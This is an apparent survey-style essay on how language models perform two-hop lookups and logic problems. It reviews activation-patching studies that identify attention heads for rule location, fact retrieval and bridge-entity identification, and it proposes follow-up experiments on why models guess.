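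A first step would be to compare the same heads before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt in the fine-tuned model attends to the first mention of Ben when the question is about Adam, and to the first mention of Erik when it is about David. If that head already showed a slight tendency to do this in the original model, fine-tuning probably strengthened the tendency. The comparison needs many pairs of prompts that differ only in the question, since a head may attend a little more to Ben because of the name or its position.

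Activation patching between the two models could test each hop separately. An experimenter would copy the vector at the end of the prompt from the fine-tuned model, just after it has found Ben, to the same place in the original model. If the original then answered "Carl", it would already have been able to make the second hop and would have lacked only the first. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may also have changed how the vector represents "Ben" in a way that the original model's later layers can't use.

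The size of the weight change offers another clue. By Allen-Zhu's reasoning, LoRA should be able to strengthen an existing skill but not create a really different one. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they updated all of Llama2-7B's weights. Repeating their experiment using LoRA with fewer and fewer added weights would show how little has to change before the model stops guessing. The heads would still need checking, because a small change to the weights can also connect existing parts in a new way.

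## Interventions on attention heads in pretrained models

Guo and colleagues measured only Llama2-7B's output probabilities, before and after fine-tuning. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of pretrained Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, without fine-tuning them on the task. They found a few attention heads that look up a rule and then a fact once the model has read the question. However, their prompts are logic problems, and most of their evidence concerns the rule lookup.

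### Two rules, three facts and a question

A typical problem looks like this:

> Rules: K or L implies M. P implies Q. Facts: K is true. L is false. P is true. Question: what is the truth value of M?

The model should reply with a short proof, "K is true. K or L implies M; M True." The prompt gives Gemma-2-9B four solved examples before the problem and Mistral-7B six. The rule about P and Q is a distractor. In the problem to be solved, P is always true, so a model can't arrive at K just by naming any true variable. Only the question makes K the right choice rather than P, much as with Carl and Frank.

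Hong and colleagues study the model just before it writes the first word of the proof, when it has no written steps to use. To write "K", it has to find the rule that ends in M and then choose the condition that is true. When models get an "or" problem wrong, their first mistake is always in this word.

Mistral-7B solves about 70% of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Both models do worse when the rule contains "and", so the analysis of these two models covers only "or" problems. Gemma-2-27B scores 86% on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

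When the question is about Q instead, Mistral-7B is right 96% of the time. The first word of that proof takes only one lookup, because "P implies Q" has a single condition. The "or" question takes a second lookup to choose between K and L. If K and L are each true with 50% probability, independently of each other, a model that finds the right rule and then picks K or L at random could start an acceptable proof up to 75% of the time, because either choice works when K and L have the same truth value. Mistral-7B's 70% on the "or" question is therefore not evidence that it reads the facts, and interventions are needed to provide that evidence.

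### Changing only the question

The main intervention is activation patching with two prompts that contain the same solved examples, rules and facts and differ in one token. The question is about M in one prompt and Q in the other, so the correct first word of the answer changes from K to P. The experimenters run the model on the question about M, replace one head's output with its output from the question about Q, and measure how far the logits shift from K towards P. A score of 0 means no shift, and 1 means the model answers as if the question were about Q.

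Patching detects only differences between the two runs, so the high-scoring heads are those that respond to the question and influence the answer. Most of the experiments use 60 pairs of prompts.

Hong and colleagues also replaced each head's query and value separately. If the query matters, the head uses the question to decide where to attend. If only the value matters, the head attends to the same place every time and copies whatever is there.

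### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

This procedure picks out 13 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B. The last column of the table describes one representative head from each family.

| Family | Heads | Layers | Position the head updates | Where its attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19–23 | "M" in the question | above 85% on the "M" that ends the right rule |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20–24 | the colon before the answer | about 50% on "M" in the question |
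| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | the colon before the answer | about 60% on the sentence "K is true" |
| Decision | 2 | 28 and 30 | the colon before the answer | about 80% on the variable "K" |

The rule-locating heads match the "M" in the question with the "M" in the rule and store information about that rule at the question. The rule-moving heads copy this information to the colon, where the model produces its next word. There, the fact-processing heads look for the relevant fact, and the decision heads attend to the variable that the model then writes.

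The percentages exclude heads' attention to the solved examples. The figure for the decision head also comes only from problems the model answers correctly.

In one of two further experiments testing these roles, Hong and colleagues swapped the positions of the two rules, which does not change the answer, and patched only the keys in the rules section. A rule-locating head should then attend to the wrong rule. Four sets of keys had the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, and three of them belong to rule-locating heads.

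The other experiment swapped the truth values of K and L, so that the right first word became L. In Mistral-7B, patching keys in the facts section shifted the answer noticeably for only one set, the one the fact-processing heads use, with a score of about 0.34. Patching the decision heads' keys there had little effect, but patching their queries at the colon gave scores of up to about 0.28. The decision heads therefore depend on what the fact-processing heads have already found, rather than reading the truth values themselves. This is direct evidence that one step uses the result of another, which the attention maps of the three-layer transformer could not provide.

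### What the 13 heads recover

Hong and colleagues next tested whether the 13 heads are enough. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the question about M, but from the question onwards they fixed every other head at its output for the question about Q. The model's preference for K over P, measured as a logit difference, still reached 94% of its usual size. They then removed one family of heads at a time and repeated the test on a circuit of 14 heads in Mistral-7B. A score of 1 is the usual preference for K, and −1 is an equally strong preference for P.

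| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Without the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Without the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Without the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Without the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Without the rule-locating heads, both models answer as if the question were still about Q, even though the other three families of heads run normally. Those three families evidently depend on the rule that the rule-locating heads find.

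The fact-processing heads matter less in this test than the other families, although the paper calls every family critical. Without them, Gemma-2-9B still slightly favors K, and its score is 60% of the way from the empty circuit's to the full circuit's. This is expected because K and P belong to different rules, so a model that found the right rule but ignored the facts would still favor K over P. The 94% therefore mainly measures the first lookup. Choosing between K and L requires the facts, and only the experiment with swapped truth values tests that choice.

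The perceptrons ran normally throughout, so they could transform the 13 heads' outputs. They probably contribute little, as in the three-layer transformer, since patching them in Gemma-2-9B mostly gave scores below 0.1. The exception is the first layer's perceptron, which earlier work treats as part of the token embedding.

### Most of the work waits for the question

Hong and colleagues call the models lazy because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question. The models search for the rule and the fact once the question has specified a variable, although they could in principle compute M and Q while processing the facts and then retrieve the result.

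This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because patching can't reveal work done before the question. Causal masking keeps the question from affecting earlier positions, so the activations there are identical in the two runs. Some preparation before the question seems likely. The rule-locating heads attend to the end of the rule, at "M" or the full stop after it, and not to "K" or "L". Either earlier heads have already copied the conditions to that position, or the rule-locating heads pass on a pointer that later heads use to find the conditions. The order of the prompt limits preparation, because the rules come before the facts and so the rule positions can't hold the truth values.

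Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, but its circuit is more parallel. Several of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly, while those in the 9B model act mostly through the decision heads. The larger model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and affect the answer when the word changes. The analysis of this model is partial because computing resources were limited, and it also covers "and" problems, so the differences may come from the harder task as well as the model's size.

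For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problem, in which each chain takes two successive steps. A model with three layers and three heads per layer reached 100% accuracy, but it processes facts earlier and mixes the steps. When the question is about the chain without "and" or "or", a linear classifier can already read the right first word at the question's position after the second layer, with more than 97% accuracy. The third layer copies it, with over 90% of its attention on that position.

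When the question is about the other chain, the first two layers produce a partial answer. This is a true variable if the rule contains "or" and a false one if it contains "and". The third layer then uses the chain's starting variables to choose the right one. The partial answer is a little like the guess among end entities in Guo and colleagues' transformer, since it narrows the options by a property that several variables may share.

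Hong and colleagues contrast this mixing with the separate stages in the pretrained models, but the difference could be due to depth. Gemma-2-9B's circuit has four steps that each use the previous result, so it needs at least four layers and can't be implemented in a three-layer model. Training a 12-layer model on the same problems would show whether the steps separate when the model has enough layers.

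### Which stages match the small lookup circuit

Guo and colleagues' three-layer sequential circuit also uses the result of one search to guide the next. The table compares its steps with those of Gemma-2-9B.

| Step | Three-layer transformer | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the facts | each child copies its parent | not traced |
| First search | "Adam" leads to Ben | "M" leads to the rule "K or L implies M" |
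| Move the result | not needed | rule-moving heads carry it to the colon |
| Second search | "Ben" leads to Carl | the rule leads to the fact "K is true" |
| Produce the answer | the second search also copies "Carl" | separate decision heads select "K" |

The two searches correspond fairly well between the models, and in both models the second search depends on the first. The extra step of moving the result comes from the prompt's wording. In the bare-symbol prompts, the question symbol is also the last token, so the result is already at the position where the model predicts the answer. In English, "Adam is the grandfather of" has four words after "Adam", so a large model that found Ben at "Adam" would have to move that result to the last token.

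Guo and colleagues' question gives the start of a chain, so the model first has to search forward by matching "Adam" with a copied parent. The logic question gives the conclusion of a rule, so the model can first match "M" directly with another "M" and then work back to the conditions.

The second search in a two-hop chain also retrieves a name that the model has not yet reached, whereas in the logic problem the rule already contains K and L, and the model uses the facts only to choose between them. A model that skips the second search in the logic problem still has an even chance of choosing correctly when exactly one condition is true, but in the kinship prompt it has found only Ben and has not retrieved anything about Carl.

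The solved examples further complicate the comparison. They show Mistral-7B the answer format and repeatedly demonstrate that the question decides which rule is relevant, whereas Guo and colleagues gave Llama2-7B no such examples. A simple follow-up would put four or six solved two-chain problems before the prompt about Adam. If Llama2-7B then preferred Carl to Frank, its even split would be partly due to not recognising the task, and researchers could trace the heads involved by patching with a changed question. If it still split evenly, the logic problem must be easier for some other reason, such as needing only one lookup to tell the two rules apart.

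### Facts that stay in use until the late layers

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider Hong and colleagues' problems one-hop. They study a wider range, with 11 logical rules and both one and two hops. In a two-hop example, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "A and B", D is true, and the model has to evaluate "C or D". The first hop is to work out that C is false, but a model could skip it here because D alone makes "C or D" true. There is no separate distractor chain, and the model answers "True" or "False" immediately, so a guess is right half the time.

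Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they replaced the outputs for one part of the prompt with an average over the whole prompt. Replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, replacing the logical expression in the middle layers, and replacing the query in the late layers. These stages came in the same order when the expression preceded the facts, so their order does not simply follow that of the text.

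In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, influence passes from the stated truth values to the places where the variables appear again, as if "True" had been copied to "A". The truth values also continue to affect the answer directly in the late layers, especially in two-hop problems. Chen and colleagues call this fact retrospection and find that it is stronger for harder rules, with an average correlation of 0.449 between difficulty and the late effect. This late effect is compatible with a second lookup, but the model could also be rechecking facts it has already used.

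They sorted the influential heads into three roles: marking boundaries between parts of the prompt, collecting information within a part, and retrieving facts. Replacing the outputs of the most important heads from all three roles with their averages lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94.8% to as low as 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads outside these roles hardly affected the model's preference for the right answer. The roles were less distinct in the other model families. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever role was targeted, and Mistral-7B's performance also dropped when the heads were chosen at random.

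These results cover only problems that the models got right. Each prompt has a partner in which a small change, usually to a truth value, reverses the answer, and a pair counts only if the model answers both prompts correctly. When the facts come first, this leaves 75–77% of the pairs for the Qwen3 models but only 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B.

A model that always answers "True" would get one prompt in every pair wrong, so it could not pass the filter. Other kinds of guessing still could. Independent coin tosses would pass 25% of the time, not far below the rate for Mistral-7B, and a crude rule such as repeating the changed truth value would also pass on some pairs. The results for the two weaker models may therefore include lucky answers as well as reasoning, and they leave out the prompts on which these models clearly failed.

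### Heads that identify a described entity

The most natural prompts come from *Read the Route* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to use a model's attention to find relevant documents. To answer "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?", a model must learn from one passage that the author was Pope John XXIII and from another where he died. The question describes the bridge, John XXIII, without naming him.

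Researchers searched Qwen3-4B for attention heads that move information from mentions of an entity to a description of it in the question, such as from mentions of John XXIII to the words "the author of Princeps Pastorum". For each head, they calculated how much of its output at a word in the question came from mentions of each entity in the passages. They selected the eight of the model's 1,152 heads that did best on 600 automatically generated questions and called them addressing heads. All eight are in layers 18 to 22 of 36. On 400 new questions, these heads ranked the described entity first 59.0% of the time.

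Liu and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages on 304 two-hop questions from MuSiQue. Each prompt contained the two relevant passages and four distractors.

| Heads replaced | Accuracy when the question describes the bridge | Accuracy when it names the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| Eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
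| Eight random heads from the same layers | 36.1–38.1% | 59.5–61.2% |

Naming the bridge removes the first hop, so the 22-point gap in the first row is roughly the accuracy the intact model loses to that hop. Replacing the addressing heads lowered accuracy by 20.4 points when the bridge was described and by 8.9 when it was named. The difference of 11.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 19.1, so the heads contribute specifically to finding the bridge, though they also help with something else. Replacing them only at the words of the description lowered accuracy to 27.0%, compared with 37.2% when they were replaced at the same number of other tokens.

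Longer questions describe each bridge through the one before it. At the words that describe the second bridge of a three-hop question, the highest-scoring entity was correct 64.0% of the time, against 34.0% by chance. For the third bridge of a four-hop question, the figures were 53.5% and 23.0%. The model can thus identify several bridges, often correctly, in a single pass before it writes anything.

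The model finds bridges at different places in the question. When Liu and colleagues read the scores only at the last word, the second bridge of three-hop questions was among the top five entities 52.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% when they used every word. For the third bridge of four-hop questions, the figures were 36.2% and 85.0%. Applying the logit lens only to the end of the prompt could therefore miss a bridge that the model had found a few words earlier. The bare-symbol task can't show this, because its question is a single symbol.

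These results do not show whether the later lookups use the earlier ones. A description often reveals what kind of entity to look for, so a head could pick a suitable city or person without having identified the previous bridge. One could test this by editing a passage so that the first description refers to someone else, adding a passage about that person, and checking whether the second bridge changes accordingly.

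The questions also concern real people and places, so the model may have memorized some of the answers. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the described entity a made-up name in 300 prompts. The heads ranked the made-up name first in 25% of cases, but in only 3% when it belonged to another entity of the same type, so they use the text to some extent. The 25% is far below the 59.0% for ordinary questions. All 300 prompts contained a similar competing entity, which makes them harder, but familiarity with the real names may also explain some of the gap.

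### What correct answers leave unknown about guessing

Disabling a small set of attention heads can make a model guess instead of reason. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that write out each step of a deduction after seeing solved examples. When they set to zero the heads that read facts, match rules and select the next step, about 3% of the total, the accuracy of the steps fell almost to nothing. Removing the same number of random heads did far less damage. Phi-4's output kept the format of a proof, and its final answer was still right in 44.6% of problems with two possible answers and 29.2% of those with three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these correct answers mainly to random guessing after a wrong chain of steps.

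An intact model that guesses may not have the same fault. Suppose Llama2-7B splits its probability evenly between Carl and Frank when the question is about Adam. It may have no head that searches for Adam's son. It may find Ben at the word "Adam" but fail to move that result to the end of the prompt. Or it may move "Ben" there and then attend equally to Carl and Frank. All three faults would give the same output, but fine-tuning would have to fix something different in each case.

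Some studies do examine failures. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* compares right and wrong predictions at the same kinds of token in written solutions, and describes correct and erroneous lines of reasoning competing inside the model. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes failures to find evidence from failures to combine it by instructing the model where to attend. Neither study covers an immediate choice between two matching chains.

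Patching with a changed question does little to find a guessing circuit, because a model that guesses gives the same output in both runs. The prompts have to differ in which names are end entities. For example, both prompts could ask about David, with Ben and Carl swapped in the other chain of the second prompt, so that Adam is the father of Carl and Carl is the father of Ben. A model that follows the links should answer "Frank" both times, while a model that guesses among end entities should split its probability between Frank and Carl in the first prompt and between Frank and Ben in the second.

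Patching heads between these two prompts would show which ones move probability from Carl to Ben, and so how the model identifies the end of a chain. In Llama2-7B, the experiment could also test whether the model subtracts parents from children, as the small transformer does. Repeating it after fine-tuning would show whether those heads stay active once the model looks facts up and its answer no longer depends on them.
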